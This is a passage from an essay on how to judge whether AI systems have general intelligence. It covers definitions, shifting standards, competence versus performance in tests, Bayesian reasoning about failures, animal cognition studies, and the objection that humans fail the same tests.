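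Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But one version of the theory they started from includes such abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists sixteen broad abilities from that version, including smell, touch and bodily coordination.

### If no single feature is necessary

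Each of these five requirements either has a counterexample or is weak enough that current models may meet it. One explanation is that "general intelligence" is a cluster term, as "game" is on Wittgenstein's account. Suppose it applies to anything with at least four of these five features: lasting memory, transfer, reliability, goals of its own and a body. Molaison lacked most of the first but had the other four, so he qualifies. For the same reason, showing that a machine has no body does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

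But if the machine has no body and no goals of its own, it has at most three of the five features, so it lacks general intelligence. If a term requires any *k* of *n* features, a critic has to show that *n* − *k* + 1 of them are missing, which here is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. This is still an argument from a necessary condition, because the machine must have at least one of these two features, even though neither is necessary by itself.

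The critic now has to defend requiring four features, because if three were enough, a machine without a body or its own goals could still qualify. She also has to avoid counting one weakness more than once. *A Definition of AGI* divides memory storage into three parts, for associations, meaning and exact wording, and GPT-5 gets zero for each. All three zeros have the same cause, so counting them as three missing features would be misleading.

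Another approach lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but only partly. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) does this with a family of averages. For *n* scores *s*, he takes the mean of *s*^*p* and raises the result to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering *p* makes the weakest scores count more. At *p* = 0, he uses the geometric mean. With scores of 100 and 25, the average is 62.5 when *p* is 1, 50 when *p* is 0 and 40 when *p* is −1.

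Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, slightly above the published total. The average falls to 16% when *p* is 0 and to 0% when *p* is −1, mainly because its score for memory is zero. He prefers to average the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 24%. He says a system that fails completely in memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average.

His formula gives strange results for people. Suppose a deaf mathematician gets full marks in nine of the ten domains and none for auditory processing. Her ordinary average is 90%. A true zero would make her geometric mean zero, so Fourati's method replaces it with a millionth of full marks. Even then her geometric mean is only about 25%. She is plainly intelligent, so either hearing doesn't belong on the list or a zero shouldn't count so heavily.

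Fourati supports his approach with the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. But this is only a correlation, so there can be exceptions. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this correlation, not the number of abilities somebody has. In people, a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among language models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure is based on just four models. If the decline is real, critics now have less reason to treat one weakness or missing feature in a model as a sign of others.

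### Shifting standards

Enthusiasts complain that critics change the requirements whenever a machine meets them. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test in 1950, and many people stopped treating it as decisive once chatbots could pass for human in versions of his test.

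Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter treated skill at chess as a sufficient condition for general intelligence. In 1997, Deep Blue gave anyone who still accepted that condition good reason to drop it, because it had the skill but could do nothing else. The four men's mistake was natural, because everyone they had seen play chess well could also learn other games and hold a conversation.

The case is different when a critic adds a new necessary condition each time a machine meets the last one. Suppose she says a machine can't be intelligent because it can't write a poem. When it writes one, she says it can't plan a holiday, and when it plans one, she says it can't remember last week. No system is perfect, so she will always find another failure to mention. If she picks each requirement because the machine fails it, the failure is no evidence about whether intelligence requires it.

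A new requirement can still be correct. In 1950 nobody thought to say that a good conversationalist must remember yesterday's conversation, because everyone people talked with could. A machine can have some of the abilities that go together in people without having the others, and this can show us requirements we had taken for granted. A critic who adds a requirement should be able to justify it without mentioning the machine, and should apply it to people as well.

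A critic who still says no after a machine meets one of her requirements has not necessarily changed her standard. If she said that intelligence requires memory and a model acquires memory, she has lost one argument against its being intelligent, but she never said that memory would be enough. If she said that memory was the only thing missing, however, she should change her mind.

Standards can also move down. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2023 that some people wanted to set the bar for AGI so high that most humans wouldn't pass it. Marcus replied that Legg was the one who had moved the bar. Eighteen months earlier, Marcus had published a definition that required human reliability or better, along with criteria for a bet, two of which ordinary people could not meet. He said there had been no controversy about the definition. He could make this reply only because he had written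 his definition down.

If a critic names a requirement in advance, nobody can choose it to fit the result. For this to be useful, she has to specify which version of the requirement counts, what score is enough, whether the system may use notes and other tools, and what she will conclude if it succeeds. If the requirement is memory, for example, she has to say whether a folder of files is acceptable. She can revise the requirement later, as long as she admits it and gives her reason.

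Writing a requirement down early doesn't make it correct. Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025 and announced in September 2026 that Astra met them, while conceding that what the model learns "dies with the run". The criteria asked a system to refine its actions using memory of the task in hand, so learning that lasted a single session was enough. Someone who thinks intelligence requires more lasting learning will reject Forrester's verdict, but will then have to explain why Molaison, who formed few lasting new memories after his surgery, was intelligent.

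## What failing a test shows about a capability

To rule out a capability because a system lacks one of its requirements, critics must show that the requirement is missing. They usually cite a test that the system failed, but a system can fail a test of something it is able to do.

Failing a test doesn't always show that a capability is missing. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is how they use that knowledge in practice. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines often forget this distinction. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" although they know the past tense of "swim". They also get lost in sentences with several clauses packed inside one another because they run out of memory, not because they don't know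 the grammar. Other failures do show missing knowledge. Someone who speaks only English can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because she doesn't know the language.

Psychologists who study infants often have to separate these two kinds of failure. Babies might drop their favourite toys because they don't know that things fall, or because they can't control their hands well, so researchers designed a test that babies could take just by looking. They put on puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them, and Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. That conclusion depends on reading a long look as surprise. Even without that reading, the test showed that the babies could tell the two scenes apart, which researchers couldn't have learned by watching them drop toys.

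A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but perhaps they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence of a missing capability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because his vocal tract can't explain it.

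### Making the comparison fair

Firestone takes three rules from research on image-recognition networks. One is to give machines the limits that people have. Tiny alterations to a picture of a cat, invisible to people, can make a network label it a dog. Human eyes can't pick up many of these alterations, so the error doesn't prove, as some researchers thought, that networks process images in a completely different way from people. When other researchers put a simulated retina in front of several networks, they could fool the networks only by adding features that looked doglike to people too. People who glimpsed the altered picture also called it a dog.

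Another rule is to test people under the same limits as machines. Some image-recognition networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't describe a pattern as "black and white bars". They confidently give some patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

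The remaining rule is to fit the test to whoever is taking it. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when their ability drops suddenly. Networks showed the same sudden drop when tested on patches that suited them. They had seemed to get worse gradually in an earlier test because the researchers had picked patches that suited people.

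Some failures remain even after these explanations are ruled out. In one experiment, researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine did little better than guessing. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still guessing after a million. Human limits can't explain the difference, since people did better. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the shapes didn't favour people in any obvious way, since even ducklings can learn the difference between "same" and "different". Firestone concludes that these networks differ from people in a way that matters.

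Researchers had also suggested that tasks like this need feedback, which is carried by connections from later stages of a network back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary. Firestone, who cites an earlier version of their work, calls their solution inefficient and brute-force. So the nine networks failed to learn "same" and "different" as people do, but it would be rash to say that no network without feedback could learn them at all.

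### Excusing people but not machines

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. It defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the system's behaviour comes to that standard. These definitions don't mention knowledge, so researchers can use them without first settling whether a model knows anything.

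A student can pass an exam by cheating or fail it because of nerves, so the result doesn't always reflect their competence. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers allow for both possibilities in people, but rarely for the second in language models. Researchers ask whether a model that does well memorised the answers, but take poor results at face value. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid treating models as human. Memorisation may be an unusually large risk with systems that have read so much text, which is a good reason to check their successes carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving their failures unchecked.

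Treating every failure as proof that a capability is absent has been called "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks other causes of failure. The best-known causes are auxiliary demands, such as confusing instructions. A model may also have too little computation available, like a student who has to do long division without paper. Or one process may interfere with another, as when a bilingual child fails a vocabulary test because words from her other language get in the way.

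A second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a model has a capability because it does the task differently from people, however well it performs. Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that no human uses. Millière and Rathkopf say this model is competent at addition, whereas a model that only looks up memorised sums is not, because it can't handle new sums.

One objection is that human thinking is the right yardstick, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and models learn from what people write. One reply is that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that we shouldn't treat every feature of them as a necessary condition. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that critics can also get the yardstick wrong by comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people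 can do.

### How much one failure should count

How far a failure should change somebody's mind depends on how likely it was if the system had the capability, and how likely it was if the system didn't. Suppose a critic thinks it equally likely that S has C or lacks it, so she gives C a probability of 0.5. Systems with C fail her test 10% of the time, and systems without C fail it 90% of the time. S fails. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that S has C is now

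(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1.

Now suppose that the test has confusing instructions, so that systems with C fail it 60% of the time. Systems without C still fail 90% of the time. The same failure leaves the probability at

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.4.

She started undecided and is still close to undecided, although the system gave the same wrong answer. The table also shows what she should think after a success, and it includes a third test whose answers have leaked, so systems without C fail it only 40% of the time.

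| Test | Failure rate with C | Failure rate without C | Probability of C after a failure | Probability of C after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Confusing instructions | 60% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Leaked answers | 10% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Confusing instructions mostly weaken the evidence from failures, whereas leaked answers mostly weaken the evidence from successes. A researcher who worries only about leaked answers will therefore have good reason to distrust many successes, but will also trust many failures that they shouldn't. Millière and Rathkopf criticize this pattern.

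The result also depends on what the critic believed beforehand. If she had other good evidence that S has C and gave it a probability of 0.9, even a failure on the clean test would lower that probability only to 0.5.

Failing many tests, which critics often cite, can be stronger evidence than failing one, but only if the failures don't all have the same cause. Suppose S fails a second test with the same failure rates as the confusing one, and the two results are independent once we know whether S has C, so that learning the first wouldn't help us predict the second. The probability that S has C falls from 0.4 to about 0.31. But suppose instead that the second test uses the same confusing instructions, and any system that fails the first test is certain to fail the second, whether or not it has C. The second failure then adds no evidence, and the probability would still be 0.4 after a thousand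 such tests.

Real tests are usually somewhere in between. A hundred questions in the same format may be closer to one test than to a hundred. Removing the auxiliary demand is often better than repeating the test. If S fails the confusing test and then independently fails the clean one, the probability of C drops from 0.4 to about 0.07. More than five further independent failures on confusing tests would be needed to bring it that low.

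### Dogs and hidden objects

Researchers have had to revise their verdicts about animals for this reason. Object permanence is the ability to keep track of things that have gone out of sight. In one standard test, a dog watches an experimenter put a treat in a small container and move the container behind a screen. The experimenter secretly leaves the treat there, then shows the dog that the container is empty. A dog that has followed what happened should look behind the screen.

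Dogs often do badly at tracking a treat hidden in a container, and early researchers concluded that they couldn't track an object they couldn't see. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the treat. When dogs did well in some experiments, other researchers suspected that they were just using the container as a clue to where to look. The container made both the failures and the successes hard to interpret.

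Some psychologists hid food in one of two boxes at opposite ends of a beam, then turned the beam while dogs watched. The dogs failed to find the food after a half turn but found it after a quarter turn. They failed again if a screen hid the turn, so they weren't finding the food by smell. The psychologists think the half turn confused the dogs because it left an empty box where the full one had been. When the beam stayed still and the owners led the dogs halfway round it, the dogs found the food, although they had just as much turning to keep track of.

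Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, report further evidence for object permanence in dogs. Their method tests whether events violate the dogs' expectations, like the puppet shows for babies. In another experiment, *People permanence*, a person hid and then moved to a second hiding place without the dog seeing the move. Dogs could still find their owner, but only some could find a stranger. Someone who had tested dogs only with strangers might have underestimated them.

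### Testing language models fairly

Millière and Rathkopf describe similar cases with language models. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One test showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better English sentence. The other checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability, without asking it a question. The models often did better on the second test. Hu and Frank concluded that answering questions about grammar was an auxiliary demand, and they found that such demands reduced the performance of smaller models the most.

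This shows that the smaller models had picked up more grammar than their answers suggested, but not that they could judge grammar when asked, which is what an editor would want. Whether the question was an auxiliary demand depends on which of these abilities someone cares about.

Andrew Lampinen (2023) re-examined an experiment in which people had done better than language models on sentences with nested clauses. In "The dogs that the boy near the gates chases bark", for example, "bark" has to agree with "dogs", although "boy" and "gates" come in between. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people might have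 been guessing on the hardest sentences before they had practised. A few examples could hardly have taught a model English grammar from scratch, so they probably just made the task clear.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, but the problem remains. More recent work finds that results also depend on how much computation a model may use before it answers. Niklas Muennighoff and his colleagues (2025) let a model write out longer reasoning and found that it did better on difficult mathematics and science questions. Jonas Geiping and his colleagues (2025) built a model that can go over a problem repeatedly without writing anything down. They gave it a sentence with a missing word, about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make small lamps and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds, the model favoured "jars" as the missing word. After more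 rounds, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", so a tester who stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that careful testing can also count against a model. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on transitive inference, such as working out that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. It got every simple three-item problem right. With longer lists, it scored 97% when animals appeared in order of size, 92% with random strings of letters, and 78% when the list put animals in the wrong order of size, so that the right answer contradicted what the model had learned about them.

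Rane and colleagues then removed words like "bigger", using a method from animal research. GPT-4o was shown two words at a time and learned by trial and error which one was correct. The correct answers followed a hidden ranking, so each word except those at the ends was correct in one pair and wrong in another. GPT-4o learned the pairs within a few attempts. But on pairs of words that had never appeared together, it scored 40%, when guessing would have scored about 50%. They conclude that it lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences.

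The pattern is hard to reconcile with a general ability, since a person who understands the idea should be able to use it in all of these tasks. But the last task also required GPT-4o to detect that six separate pairs formed a single ranking. It might have been able to make the inference but failed to detect that the task called for it. Telling it that the words have a fixed order, then checking whether its score recovers, would help test this explanation.

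### Succeeding if it tried

A model may have a capability even if it does badly on a test. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, under suitable conditions. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, similarly treat abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning tendencies that can appear in more than one way.

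A model can try, in the sense that matters here, without wanting anything. Developers train chatbots to refuse to explain how to make explosives, and a chatbot that refuses will score zero on a test about explosives. It hasn't tried to answer, so we can infer little from the zero about its knowledge of chemistry. A model that has misunderstood a question hasn't tried to answer that question either.

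"Suitable conditions" are harder to define. They have to include clear instructions, or almost nothing would count as having any capabilities, but they can't include everything that could help, or almost everything would count as having too many. Most people could speak Finnish after five years in Helsinki, but that doesn't mean they can speak it now. The same difficulty comes up when a tester trains a model further on examples of a task, because a little training may get the model to use an ability it already had, while a lot may give it a new one.

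"Reliably" matters as well, since a single success or failure may be a fluke. Repeating a test can quickly show whether a system is reliable under the test's conditions. A system that would succeed half the time has about one chance in a thousand of failing ten independent attempts in a row. After ten straight failures, a tester can be fairly sure that the system isn't reliable under those conditions, but she can't tell from the failures whether the conditions were suitable.

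### What would show that a capability is absent

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a critic who says that S lacks C is claiming that S wouldn't reliably succeed even if it tried under suitable conditions. She can't test every suitable condition, but she can make the other explanations of S's failures unlikely.

A researcher testing for a capability should begin with tests that have little in common except that they require it. If a model fails at transitive inference with animals, with letters and with trial and error, the failures can't all be due to a feature of the animal questions. She should also remove any auxiliary demands she can find. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes it hard to line up the digits of a sum like 100100100 + 999999.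 Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem, so researchers should reduce it before judging whether a model can add.

The critic then has to make a serious attempt to get the system to succeed. For a language model, this means trying different prompts, giving examples, allowing enough computation, and providing any software that doesn't do the task for it. It helps to let someone who expects the system to succeed choose the prompts, because that person will try harder.

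Finally, a tester should look for an explanation of the failure. A good explanation can justify a negative verdict with very little testing, as it does for a calculator, but it can also overturn one. Researchers have trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Millière and Rathkopf describe how such a network can learn a method that works for any sum but still do badly on new sums, because answers it memorised earlier interfere with the method. Its score improves later in training, as the memorised answers fade. A tester who saw only the earlier low score would not know that the network had already learned the method.

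Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find structures inside a network that look like the right method but contribute little to what the network does. To show that a method matters, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether the network's answers change.

### When an excuse can be tested

Critics can fairly object that these standards make it too easy to defend a system. Whatever test it fails, somebody can blame the wording, the time limit, or an obstacle nobody has identified yet. Firestone himself concedes that Nim might one day learn language through an even more accommodating test. If that possibility rules out a negative verdict, we can never say that anything lacks any capability.

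An excuse for a failed test deserves attention only if it names a particular obstacle and implies that the system will do better without it. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he couldn't see the questioner. An admirer might have said that Hans could do arithmetic but got nervous when he couldn't see anyone. If so, Hans should have done well when he could see a questioner who didn't know the answer. Pfungst tested this too, and Hans failed. Hans had been responding to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

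Language models have prompted a similar dispute. Taylor Webb and his colleagues reported in 2023 that models could solve puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and his colleagues replied in 2024 that a shuffled alphabet makes the solver count positions, which models do badly. They added that a model can solve the puzzles if it can write and run code to count.

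This excuse passes part of the test, because it describes an obstacle and the model did better without that obstacle. But the code may have done more than count, which a critic could check by reading it. If the model worked out for itself that the last letter moves two places and used the code only to find the letter, the tool removed an obstacle. If the code also found the pattern, the critic should give the model less credit, although the model did write the code.

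Help can create an ability as well as reveal one, so a tester should give the same help to a system that plainly lacks the capability. If that system also starts to pass, the help itself probably explains the passes. The tester should also impose the supposed obstacle on people who plainly have the capability, as Firestone did with the list of labels. If it makes them fail too, it becomes a much more believable excuse for the system's failure.

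Each excuse for a failed test that a defender checks and has to abandon leaves fewer good explanations for the failure other than a missing capability. She can always think of another excuse, but a critic can reasonably conclude that the capability is absent without ruling out every one. For example, it would be unreasonable to keep saying that the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic on the grounds that nobody had yet tested him on a warmer day.

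To excuse a failure, an obstacle must also be separate from the capability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf accept the question in Hu and Frank's experiment as an auxiliary demand because it lowered the models' scores and because answering it differs from being sensitive to grammar. It is harder to say what is separate from general intelligence. A swimming coach can ignore a failure caused by instructions in Finnish, since understanding Finnish isn't part of swimming, but working out what a new task requires is a large part of general intelligence. Someone who defends a model's general intelligence can still blame a failure on blurred images, a faulty connection or too little computation, but can't as easily excuse the model for failing to understand a clearly explained task.

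## The objection that many people fail the same tests

People often fail clearly explained tasks too. The human-failure objection uses this fact against critics who infer from a failed test that a machine lacks general intelligence. It is a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by showing that something false follows from it. If T is the test that the machine failed, the argument is:

1. If failing T shows that general intelligence is absent, then everyone who fails T lacks general intelligence.
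2. Many people who fail T plainly have general intelligence.
3. Therefore failing T does not show that general intelligence is absent.

The blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* makes an early version of the objection. The blogger understood Gary Marcus to argue that GPT lacked common sense because it made ridiculous mistakes that no human would make. The blogger put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old and suggested that people's understanding of the world is also a set of messy habits of thought that often work well.

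The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. The second is hard to reject for the tests below, but the first is easier to reject because the same wrong answer may have different causes in a person and a machine. Even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that any machine has general intelligence, since a calculator would also fail these tests.

### Reasoning tests that most people fail

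In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. You have to say which cards must be turned over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird reported in 1970 that only 5 of 128 people chose the right pair.

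Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005, has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to work out what the ball costs. Many people answer ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The correct answer is five cents. Of 3,428 people who took the test, most of them American students, 17% got all three questions right and 33% got none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, only 48% got all three.

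In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was outspoken, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Some psychologists think many of them took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. If so, those students misread the question but reasoned correctly.

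The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932. He told them that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, and asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had seen only a black bear and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. Many villagers who had never been to school answered like this, while those with even a little schooling usually solved the problem. But it is sensible not to rely on a stranger's word, and the man's reply doesn't show that he couldn't draw the conclusion.

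The results from Wason's and Frederick's tests support the objection best, because misunderstanding is less likely to explain them. In Wason's test, 96% of subjects failed, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

### People who fail the Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge tries to work out from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person. In two such tests run by Jones and Bergen, judges took people for machines about a third of the time. Judges recognised real people as human only 66% of the time in the online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). The figure was 67% in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where each judge spoke to one person or one program.

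In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, and then chose which was the person. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and workers on the online platform Prolific, played 1,023 games. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when it was prompted to act like an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. They chose it 36% of the time with a plainer prompt, and chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

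Judges had to pick either the person or the program as the human, so the person failed whenever the judge picked the program. People paired with GPT-4.5 using the 19-year-old persona therefore failed 73% of the time, although they were all plainly intelligent. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how human someone seems, not how intelligent they are. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they were unusually accurate when they picked someone as the human because that person didn't know something.

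The objection succeeds when the test is the Turing test. Alan Turing accepted something similar in 1950, when he allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly on the test. But few critics now cite failure on the Turing test as evidence that models lack intelligence. They are more likely to say that passing it proves little.

### Errors in the answer key

Sometimes people "fail" a test because the official answers are wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, 30 from each, on subjects such as morality, irony and other people's beliefs. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time.

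The task in one benchmark is to judge whether a remark is supportive. People agreed with its answers only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. It seems unreasonable to say that these people don't understand support.

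A model that agreed with 80% of the official answers would have done better than the people in this study, but it would seem to fall short of human ability to anyone who assumed that people score 100%. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tests, so their results don't suggest that answers to mathematics questions are equally unreliable. But the results show that anyone who cites a human failure rate should first check that the people were wrong, rather than the official answers.

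### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument in June 2025 about people failing the same tests. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

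Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but hardly ever with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts with eight discs, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Models mostly failed River Crossing with only three actors and three agents, which takes 11 moves. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the point where accuracy collapsed, although they were usually well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

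People pointed out that humans also make mistakes on long Tower of Hanoi problems. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus praised the Apple paper but called this a weakness in its argument, and accepted that many people go wrong with eight discs. One of his two answers, which he repeats in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, is that AGI should be as reliable as a calculator. This doesn't answer the objection, because general intelligence doesn't require that much reliability.

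His other answer is that people often fail because they run out of memory, which can't explain the failure of a system with gigabytes of it. This answer is more relevant because it identifies a difference between people and machines that might affect what a failure shows. But storing a lot of data is different from keeping track of where the discs are, just as a person with an encyclopedia beside her could still lose her place after a hundred moves.

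Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, told Marcus that his concern was how the models failed, and that the paper's argument was not that models are unintelligent because they have limits and people don't. The models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt gave them the method and they only had to follow it. The objection about human failure doesn't apply to this argument if people do better once they know the method. That seems likely for an adult with plenty of time and a set of real discs, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any people on the puzzles.

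### Whether the puzzles were fair

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models' failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. According to Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, this comment, which Lawsen wrote largely with the model Claude Opus, began as a joke and contained mathematical errors. But one of its main criticisms was correct. When the boat holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this. A boat that holds *k* people, where *k* is less than 4, can take at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, which is five when *k* is 3.

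Lawsen also estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write down each move. The solution for 15 discs would therefore take over 300,000 tokens, while Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi problems with more than 12 discs when they revised their paper. They replied that their main results still held, because the models' accuracy collapsed well before these limits. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes stop early to avoid a very long answer, but this doesn't explain an illegal move near the start.

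A sudden drop in the number of complete solutions could come from a modest rate of small slips, in a person or a machine. If a solver gets each move right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it has about an 8% chance of making 255 moves without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 77%. But Claude went wrong within 50 moves with 12 discs, although it got through more than 100 with ten. If it had slipped at a constant rate, the first mistake should have come at about the same point in both puzzles, on average. The longer puzzle seems to have made Claude worse at the early moves too.

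When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disc puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are common in training data, so writing one may show little understanding. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the models couldn't carry out a method they could write down.

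*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among the answers. One difficult step took 18 votes. In a sample answer, the model applies a fixed rule of moving the smallest disc clockwise if the last move was of another disc. This shows that a model can follow the method reliably with the right software, though the software removed the need to plan or keep track of a long solution.

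Newer models may still have limits of the kind that Apple's researchers described. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles that become harder in a controlled way. But eight discs is outdated as a limit for language models in general. Commenters on Marcus's post were already reporting that chatbots had solved the puzzle with eight or nine discs.

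### Inattention and lack of schooling

A critic might say that people fail reasoning tests because they are careless or haven't been to school, and would pass with a little help. On this view, people have the competence but perform badly, while the machine fails because it lacks the competence.

Some of the evidence supports her. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a drinking-age version of Wason's puzzle. The students had to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, with cards for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None solved the version with letters and numbers. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar improvement with a question about heart attacks. 65% of people made the same kind of mistake as in the Linda problem when asked for percentages, but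 only 25% did when asked how many out of 100 people.

But carelessness doesn't explain all these failures. In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Frederick reported on 59 studies, mainly of the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants. Many participants kept their wrong answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

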